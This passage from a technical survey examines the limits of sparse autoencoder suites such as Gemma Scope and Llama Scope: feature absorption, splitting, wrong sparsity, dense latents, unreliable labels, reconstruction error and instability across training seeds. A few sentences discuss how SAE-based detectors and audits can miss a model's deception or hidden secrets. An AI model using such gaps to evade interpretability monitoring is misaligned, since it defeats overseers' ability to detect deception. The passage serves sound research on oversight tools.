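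The main example is a method for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts, such as news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are vectors that represent their meaning. It then selects latents that predict readership and has a language model describe them. Each description, such as "surprise", is a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or selecting directly from the embeddings, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

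The other example comes from Anthropic's work on how a language model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was already active before the model wrote the next line, which ended with that word. The researchers could not have trained a probe for this plan without first guessing that it existed.

Peng and colleagues also explain why unreliable latents do less damage in such tasks. Suppose a latent for surprising headlines misses half of them. It is a poor detector, but a researcher only needs to get the hypothesis that surprise matters from it once. The researcher can then label all the headlines for surprise by other means and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

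The distinction fits most of the comparisons above, but SAEs don't always win when the concept is unknown. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences, and its activations conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. But the researchers could also identify this problem by inspecting the errors of an ordinary logistic regression. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, both a punctuation latent and logistic regression led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop.

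SAEs quickly showed Smith and colleagues that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. They thought they could plausibly have found this without SAEs, given more time. Auditing a model for a secret also involves searching for something unknown, and there Cywiński and colleagues got better results by prefilling the model's reply than by using SAEs.

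An SAE can still be more convenient than these alternatives. Logistic regression gives one direction that combines everything separating two groups, while an SAE gives several latents that a researcher can examine individually, often with labels already on Neuronpedia. Logistic regression also needs two labelled groups to compare. The dataset examples had such groups, but a researcher tracing an unexpected plan in a poem does not have them.

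The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is also less relevant to released suites than the evidence against SAEs in steering and probing. AxBench and the probing studies used Gemma Scope, whereas the headline study trained a new SAE on text embeddings and the rhyme study used a related type of sparse network on one of Anthropic's models. Peng and colleagues call both "SAEs" for convenience. A direct test of Gemma Scope would give researchers an unexplained behaviour in Gemma 2 and compare how quickly they found its cause with and without the suite.

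## Do the latents mean what their labels say?

A researcher who explores a model with a released suite relies mostly on the latents' labels. AxBench and the relabelling by Jørgensen and Hansen showed that many of these labels are misleading. Even a latent with a sensible label can fail to fire on some examples of its concept, cover only part of the concept, contain traces of others, or fire too often for any short description to fit.

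### Feature absorption

To measure how often a latent misses its concept, researchers need a concept whose right answer is always known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line about a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They did this for the residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents at every layer. Most letters had one latent that stood out, but no SAE's letter latents performed as well as the probes.

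In the layer 3 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires). For example, a latent that fired on 700 of 1,000 S words and on 30 other words would have a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.81.

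One of the words that latent 6510 misses is "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 would have.

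Chanin and colleagues then set each active latent to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters' scores. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from this latent before zeroing it, the effect disappeared, so the latent's contribution to predicting the letter S came entirely from that component. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

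Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, as in the example of animals and snakes. Suppose the first entry of an activation stands for "starts with S" and the second for the word "short", so "sand" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two latents for "short", while one with (1, 0) and (1, 1) needs only one, and both reconstruct the two words perfectly. If 25% of all tokens start with S and 5% are "short", the first dictionary has an average L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. In the second, the S latent fires on only 20% of tokens, so the average is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, a sixth lower. An L1 penalty is also lower for the second dictionary. With directions of length 1, the activations for "short" sum to 1 + 1 = 2 in the first dictionary and √2 ≈ 1.41 in the second. The S latent can be inactive on "short" because an SAE's encoder is separate from its decoder.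 If the S latent's encoder weights are (1, −1), its input is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features, keeping each feature's frequency the same across two tests. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with the most common one, the latent for the most common feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

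In the real SAEs, they counted a case as absorption only if every main latent for the letter was inactive, the probe was right, and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. This misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly, so the measured rate is probably too low. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

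Their test stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and changing the original word has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this limit by comparing latents' contributions along the probe's direction instead of measuring their effect on the answer. Spelling is also an unusual concept, with a clear hierarchy and thousands of words under each letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) still measures absorption with first letters, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds families of other concepts.

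In practice, a detector built on a latent may have unpredictable gaps. A latent for deceptive statements might fire on most of them but miss a kind of deception that has its own latent. Tuning the SAE doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

Google DeepMind reports no absorption rates for Gemma Scope 2, so it is unknown whether Matryoshka training gave it less absorption than Gemma Scope. Removing absorption would make reconstruction somewhat worse at a fixed L0. In the example above, a dictionary without absorption needs an L0 of 0.30 instead of 0.25 for the same reconstruction.

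### Feature splitting

At layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105 has two latents for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training a classifier on a letter's best latent, then adding the next best one. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, they count the second latent as part of a split. Adding the second latent raises the score sharply for L but hardly changes it for N.

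Splitting is less harmful than absorption. A researcher who finds both L latents can combine them to recover the whole concept, and the distinction between capital and lowercase letters may be useful for some purposes. The researcher would have to find every specific latent that has absorbed part of a concept to recover it.

Splitting makes it unclear whether the extra latents in a wide SAE represent concepts that a narrower SAE misses, or finer versions and combinations of concepts it already has. For instance, a "red car" latent lets an SAE describe a red car with one latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "car". Lieberum and colleagues thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty pushes wide SAEs towards such combinations.

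Gemma Scope's measurements on its multi-width series at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B don't show whether the additional latents in wider SAEs are new concepts or fragments of old ones. Most latents in the wider SAEs fired less often, but the average firing rate has to fall in either case if L0, the average number of latents active per token, stays the same as the SAE gets wider. With an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on one in 328 tokens in the narrowest SAE, which has 16,384 latents, and on one in about 10,500 in the widest, which has 524,288.

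He and colleagues conclude from an example in Llama Scope that wider SAEs can learn "entirely new features" and not just combinations of existing ones. They started with a latent for harmful historical events in the narrower SAE at layer 15 of the residual stream, then collected the latents with the most similar decoder directions, including 24 from the SAE with 131,072 latents. GPT-4o described each one from the examples that activated it most strongly. One latent in the wide SAE fired only on texts about Brexit, while the most similar latent in the narrower SAEs had the label "Historical movements".

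The example shows that the wide SAE is more specific about Brexit, but feature splitting would also produce a more specific counterpart to a general latent. Comparing the Brexit latent only with its nearest neighbour also cannot rule out that it is a combination of the narrower SAE's latents. The narrower SAE might represent Brexit with separate latents for Britain, the European Union and referendums, none of which would need to be very similar to the Brexit direction. A stronger test would try to rebuild that direction from a few of the narrower SAE's latents and check whether they fire together on texts about Brexit. If the Brexit latent passed, it could disprove the claim that wide SAEs learn only combinations, but one case from one neighbourhood at one layer would not show how many of the 131,072 latents are new.

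### The effect of a wrong L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE's L0, the average number of latents active per token, has a correct value, which is the number of features active on an average token. If L0 is lower than that, training gives the SAE the wrong directions. Papers that introduce SAEs usually present L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

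They illustrate this with an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. Feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1). A is active alone on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. They ask where the latent for A should point.

| Direction of the latent for A | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
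| (0.6, 0.4), scaled to length 1 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154 |

The mixed direction reconstructs activations better, although it represents neither feature correctly. The example keeps the second latent fixed at (0, 1). If that latent could also change, it could turn towards (1, 1) and reduce the error to zero, because B never occurs without A here. This change in the second latent would be absorption.

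Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's general proof doesn't depend on such a hierarchy. Suppose the latent for feature i fires on some tokens where feature j is also active but j's latent is not among the K largest. If the latent for i turns slightly towards j, by an amount ε, the expected error initially changes at the rate

−2 · P · E[mᵢmⱼ]

P is the probability of this situation, and E[mᵢmⱼ] is the average product of the two features' strengths when it occurs. On other tokens, the turn adds an error proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small, so some mixing always reduces the error.

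The strengths in this proof are positive, so it explains only why latents pick up positive amounts of other features. The evidence for negative amounts comes from experiments with artificial data. In one, five features were each active 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Four of its latents each acquired a component of the fifth feature, which was positive if the features tended to occur together and negative if they tended to occur apart. The researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry in a real SAE might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

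In a larger experiment with a correct L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The wrong dictionary would therefore have looked better on a plot of reconstruction against L0, the kind of plot that both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope relied on to compare designs. Mixing affected every latent at an L0 of 5. It also occurred at an L0 of 18, but many latents remained correct.

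Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents contain some of the same frequent feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared direction have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The researchers trained SAEs with different L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. The average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that used 16 latents also performed best at about 200. The researchers put the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at around 200 to 250.

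Most public SAEs have an L0 well below this estimate, including all of Llama Scope's and Qwen-Scope's, most of Gemma Scope 2's, and Gemma Scope's canonical ones, which Google chose for an L0 near 100. If the estimate is right and applies to other models, a typical latent in these suites is a mixture of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason for disappointing steering results, because turning up one latent would also turn up fragments of many other features, in combinations the model never normally produces.

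However, they inferred the problem from the listed L0 values and did not test the released SAEs for mixing. Their measure has a broad minimum at some layers, so they recommend it more for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. The earlier first-letter results, which Chanin also worked on, are hard to reconcile with a correct L0 of 200. Gemma Scope's individual letter latents had the highest F1 scores at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 varied between letters, and Chanin and colleagues warned against inferring an optimal L0 from the averages. The two studies also measure different things, because a classifier with 16 latents can compensate for imprecise ones, while a single latent has to detect the letter alone.

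Gemma Scope users can at least compare several levels of sparsity to see whether a finding persists at a higher L0, which Llama Scope users cannot do. Further training may not repair an SAE that was too sparse from the start. In the artificial data, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to the correct 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Llama Scope's K-annealing also lowers L0 during training, which is the safer direction, but it may lower it too far.

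### Dense latents

Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of dense latents, which fire on a large share of all tokens, in Gemma Scope. Other researchers had seen a similar cluster in TopK SAEs, but not in Gated SAEs.

Dense latents use up much of an SAE's L0. Forty latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would account for an average of 12 active latents per token. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues aimed to keep the share of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2%. A Llama Scope SAE with an L0 of 50 always meets this target, because at most 50/0.1 = 500 latents can fire that often, which is 1.5% of the 32,768 latents in the narrower SAE.

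*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that dense latents reflect directions in the model's activations. Many researchers had suspected that they were a fault of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents, although it should have developed some again if training itself produced them. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

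The dense latents must therefore respond to something in the activations. But training still determines whether an SAE represents that signal with dense latents. Gated SAEs lack the cluster of dense latents, and Google DeepMind eliminated latents that fire more than 10% of the time in Gemma Scope 2 by adding a frequency penalty.

Sun and colleagues also found that most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. To score each latent, they compared it with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and took the highest product. Two similarities of −0.95, for example, give a score of 0.90. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

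Sun and colleagues then sorted Gemma Scope's dense latents by what they seem to track.

| Type | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word type predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8 in early layers |
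| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in a particular text | Steering brings up that topic |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Removing some of them changes how certain the model's prediction is |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | One pair of latents reconstructs most of it |

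It makes sense for a model to keep some of this information available at all times. For example, the length of the sentence so far helps predict a full stop.

The context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with fixed labels. At layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 form an opposite pair. In one news text, the first fired on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, one fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a judge model which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the eleven most successful pairs, 2% to 5% of judgments were undecided when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may store the current topic, like a register, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put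 into words.

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper overstates the results. They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and think some may be noisy combinations of sparse features. Dense latents often fire together, so an SAE could also reconstruct the right signals from directions that don't match the model's own. Removing some nullspace latents had almost no effect. The retraining test shows that dense latents have a source in the model, but not that each one is a feature.

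Sun and colleagues say their results challenge penalties designed to remove dense latents, such as the one in Gemma Scope 2. Removing dense latents may not matter to someone searching for texts about a topic, but it matters more in circuit analysis, where a latent that controls how certain the model's predictions are could be an important part of the explanation.

### How well labels predict activations

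Automatic labels capture something real about most latents, but the tests behind this conclusion are lenient. Even an SAE with random weights scored above zero in the test by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. In Google DeepMind's test of Gemma Scope 2, the SAE's width and L0 had little effect on the scores. If a low L0 causes as much mixing as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe, this test does not detect it. *AbsTopK* (2025) omits the automated score because other researchers have questioned the score's reliability.

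Many labels are based on a tiny part of a latent's activity. In the Gemma Scope demo SAE, the average latent fires on 71 of every 16,384 tokens, or about 20,000 times in Neuronpedia's 4.7 million tokens of examples. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o a latent's 20 strongest cases, and 20 cases would be only 0.1% of those 20,000. Weaker activations may follow a different pattern. They point out that TopK and JumpReLU are meant to remove weak activations that have little to do with a latent's main meaning, but ratings based on the strongest cases can't show whether this worked.

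The examples that activate a latent most strongly also can't show where it fails to fire. For latent 6510, they would all be words that start with S, and nothing would suggest that "short" is missing. A test that includes texts where the latent doesn't fire could reveal such a failure, but only if one of those texts contains a word the latent should have fired on.

The alphabet latents concern the letter of the next token, so the text that activates them is the wrong evidence for a label. A label based on the tokens they promote is more likely to be right. Other labels are correct but too vague to tell latents apart. He and colleagues' map of 36 latents related to threats to humanity includes four labeled "COVID-19". The map covers three SAEs, so at least two of the four belong to the same one. They may fire on different aspects of the pandemic, but their labels don't distinguish them.

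A researcher who needs to rely on a latent can test it as Chanin and colleagues tested the letter latents, by collecting examples of the concept without using the latent, counting how many it misses, and checking which other latents fire on the missed examples. The first step is the difficult one for a concept like deception, because few collections of text have reliable labels for it.

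## How much do the dictionaries miss, and would a second training run find the same latents?

Checking latents' labels cannot reveal a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. Whatever the latents fail to capture ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which circuit researchers keep as an error term and most other users ignore.

### What is in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. "Dark matter" is their name for the part of an activation that an SAE leaves unexplained. For each SAE, they looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

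x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted B, along with a constant term, on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. If the error were random noise, B would predict none of it. B typically predicted about half of the error's variance, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was even more predictable than its direction.

If a matrix can predict an SAE's error from the activation, that suggests the SAE is missing whole directions. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the first entry of a two-entry activation and ignores the second. Its error is (0, 4) on the activation (3, 4) and (0, 2) on (1, 2), so a matrix that keeps only the second entry predicts the error perfectly. Suppose instead that the SAE has a latent for the second entry, but the latent fires only above 2. If the second entry is 0, 1 or 3, the error in that entry is 0, 1 or 0, and no straight line fits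 all three values. Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that a matrix can predict "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

The linear part includes more than a correction for length. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the real activations. If B predicted only this shortfall, its predictions would point the same way as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

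Wider dictionaries reduce the total error, but at the two middle layers with the most Gemma Scope SAEs, nearly all of the reduction was in linear error. At a fixed L0, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant from 16,384 latents to about a million. This fits the idea that linear error includes features that a wider SAE would learn. Engels and colleagues extrapolated from seven widths and estimated that some error of both kinds would remain at any width. However, at the four other layers they examined, nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as width increased.

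Nonlinear error could come from an encoder that picks the wrong latents, as in the threshold example. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that chooses latents step by step for each activation. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error barely changed, so a better choice of latents from the same dictionary would not remove the nonlinear error.

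They also trained new SAEs on each kind of error to look for features the first SAE had missed. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small but consistent with nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features. Nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions, since both kinds of error raised the next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

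Wide and narrow SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens, which may be the most useful result for someone working with a suite. If an SAE has a large error on an important passage, a wider one is unlikely to fix it. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted at most about 10% of the error, so a circuit researcher can trace little of the error back to earlier latents.

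Engels and colleagues suggest giving future SAEs a small linear path for the directions they fail to learn. The path would have to be narrow, because an unrestricted one could copy the whole activation, leaving nothing for the latents to reconstruct.

### Chat models, other languages and long texts

An SAE may miss more on text or models that differ from those it was trained on. The large rise in loss that Lieberum and colleagues measured on the multilingual Europarl texts is an average, so users cannot tell from it which concepts the SAEs miss. Failures like that of the "living room" latent, which did not activate on French texts, could contribute to the rise.

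The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams found that base-model SAEs mostly carry over to chat models, judging mainly by how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions. He and colleagues report that one Llama Scope SAE raised the loss by 0.090 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 0.162 on the base model. The increase is more likely smaller on the chat model because further training had already made that model worse at predicting ordinary text, so an imperfect reconstruction does less additional damage. It is hard to believe that the SAE suits the chat model better than the model it was trained on.

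A small rise in loss can also hide the absence of features that only the chat model has. Such a feature may matter on very few tokens. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse at the first token of a 400-token reply, and the SAE has no latent for the feature behind that decision. If the loss rises by 3 on the first token and not at all on the others, the average rises by

3 / 400 = 0.0075

This is less than a tenth of the 0.090 above, even though the reconstruction may have turned a refusal into an answer. The loss also measures how well the model predicts existing text. Once a refusal has begun, its remaining words are easy to predict with or without the missing feature.

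Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap between their SAE probes and a linear probe by fine-tuning Gemma Scope's SAEs on conversations, which is some evidence that the original SAEs lacked information about chat. A more direct test would replace the chat model's activations with a base-model SAE's reconstructions as it writes replies, and count how often it still refuses, follows instructions or keeps to a requested format.

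Llama Scope's handling of long texts raises a similar question, because He and colleagues cut every training document to 1,024 tokens. In contexts of 8,192 tokens, reconstruction error rose by 12% and L0 rose from 50 to 55. If the SAE had explained 70% of the variance before, it would now explain

1 − 0.30 × 1.12 = 0.664

or about 66%. The change in L0 is visible only because the released SAEs use a threshold instead of TopK. The average drop is modest, but it could still conceal a large error on a few features that only long documents need, such as those that keep track of something mentioned thousands of tokens earlier.

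### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the model's own features, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

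The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs starts with pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

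The two training runs had only 42% of their latents in common. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Matching each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same share, so the result does not depend much on the pairing method.

Additional training runs matched more latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs one trained. Unmatched latents tended to fire rarely and their labels scored lower, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words.

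Earlier work had found more agreement between training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier figures of more than 90% shared latents for GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. In the new tests, ReLU and Gated SAEs also agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Agreement fell as the width or K increased and rose with longer training.

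Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for that suite from the released weights. If a latent at layer 12 resembles one at layer 13, the shared seed may also be part of the reason. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it explains the good results of a study that matched latents between adjacent Gemma Scope layers.

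Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs trained from extra seeds, which would allow a direct test on JumpReLU SAEs. Llama Scope is closer to the SAEs in the seed study, because He and colleagues trained it with TopK on a similar model, at one of the same widths. It would be surprising if a second run of Llama Scope reproduced most of the latents in its wide MLP dictionaries.

If an auditor searches one dictionary for a latent about deceiving users and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because a training run with a different seed might have produced one. A latent that the auditor finds can still be useful if tests on the model confirm its effect.

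A low share of matching latents also doesn't mean that the second SAE captures different information. Suppose the first SAE covers a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second covers it with

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The two sets of directions span the same space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the latents would count as shared.

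Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in an independently trained SAE, across several models, layers, widths and SAE designs. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare spellings or strings. But they reflected low-dimensional regions that reappeared from run to run, and each SAE divided those regions differently. In artificial data, SAEs could recover such a region without recovering the same directions each time.

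This qualifies the result of Paulo and Belrose but does not refute it. Groups of latents may be reproducible, and the latents that matter most to the model are more likely to reappear in a second training run. But Neuronpedia's labels, and most claims in papers that use the suites, describe individual latents.

### The search for canonical units

Some researchers had hoped that a sufficiently wide SAE would produce a definitive list of a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say such a list would have to be unique, complete (missing no features) and atomic (containing no feature that can be divided further). The seed experiments are evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths.

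Stitching tests whether a narrow SAE is complete by adding a latent to it from a wider one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent brings information that the narrow SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the narrow SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. The new latent can then replace the similar ones already there.

They applied this to eight GPT-2 Small SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Wider SAEs contained both kinds of latent. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

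| SAE | Error when the "make sure" latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

The narrow SAE's increase in error on these inputs is twice as large, as one would expect if it had no latent for the phrase. Leask and colleagues found 657 latents in the wider SAE with no close counterpart in the narrower one, and on average these latents showed the same pattern. Stitching could also settle whether Llama Scope's Brexit latent is new. One would add the latent to the narrower SAE and measure the error on texts about Brexit.

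To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each of the 49,152 original directions with about four of them. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many of these parts resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of a similar size, which suggests that wide SAEs build some latents by combining simpler ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this because a single "red car" latent can replace separate latents for "red" and "car".

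In a test of the decompositions, a language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough sense of the topic would often have been enough.

The Einstein example does not prove that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. A model could have a single feature for him and still place it near the directions for physics and Germany, because related concepts are useful in similar contexts. A meta-SAE would then find the same parts. The meta-SAE in the example also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decomposition of the latents is far from complete.

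The evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete is therefore stronger than the evidence that their latents are not atomic. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very wide SAEs. They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Reconstruction and interpretability scores should be much worse when there are no learned features to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In one version they used the untrained models, and in others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

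A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. For many of the larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, the random and trained versions had similar scores. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. Scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

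The difference between the noise control and the random models suggests an explanation. In a random model, the word "serendipity" is still embedded as the same vector every time, and even random layers turn equal inputs into related outputs. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "serendipity", which is very easy to label.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents mostly activated on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. The usual scores did not show this difference between the SAEs.

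Given these results, a high average score for Gemma Scope's or Llama Scope's labels does not show that the latents reflect anything the model learned. A latent that fires on many different words with a common meaning is better evidence than one that fires on a single word, even if both have accurate labels. The results don't imply that SAEs find nothing in trained models, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They also don't apply equally at every scale, since scores separated trained from random models better in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

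### Dictionaries with random parts

Another null test uses a real language model but randomizes part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in the normal way, then repeated the training with some weights frozen at random values. They did not test the released suites.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents identify a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

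| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The baseline with a frozen decoder does well at probing with one latent but poorly at editing, while the one whose decoder is kept near its initial values does well at editing but poorly at probing with one latent.

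Across models, layers and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per comparison, the tests could have missed small differences. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, all the editing scores were between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test hardly distinguished the SAEs there.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. In the second row, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting close enough to reach a given feature exactly is vanishingly small. But a direction that keeps 0.8 of its random start still has

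√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

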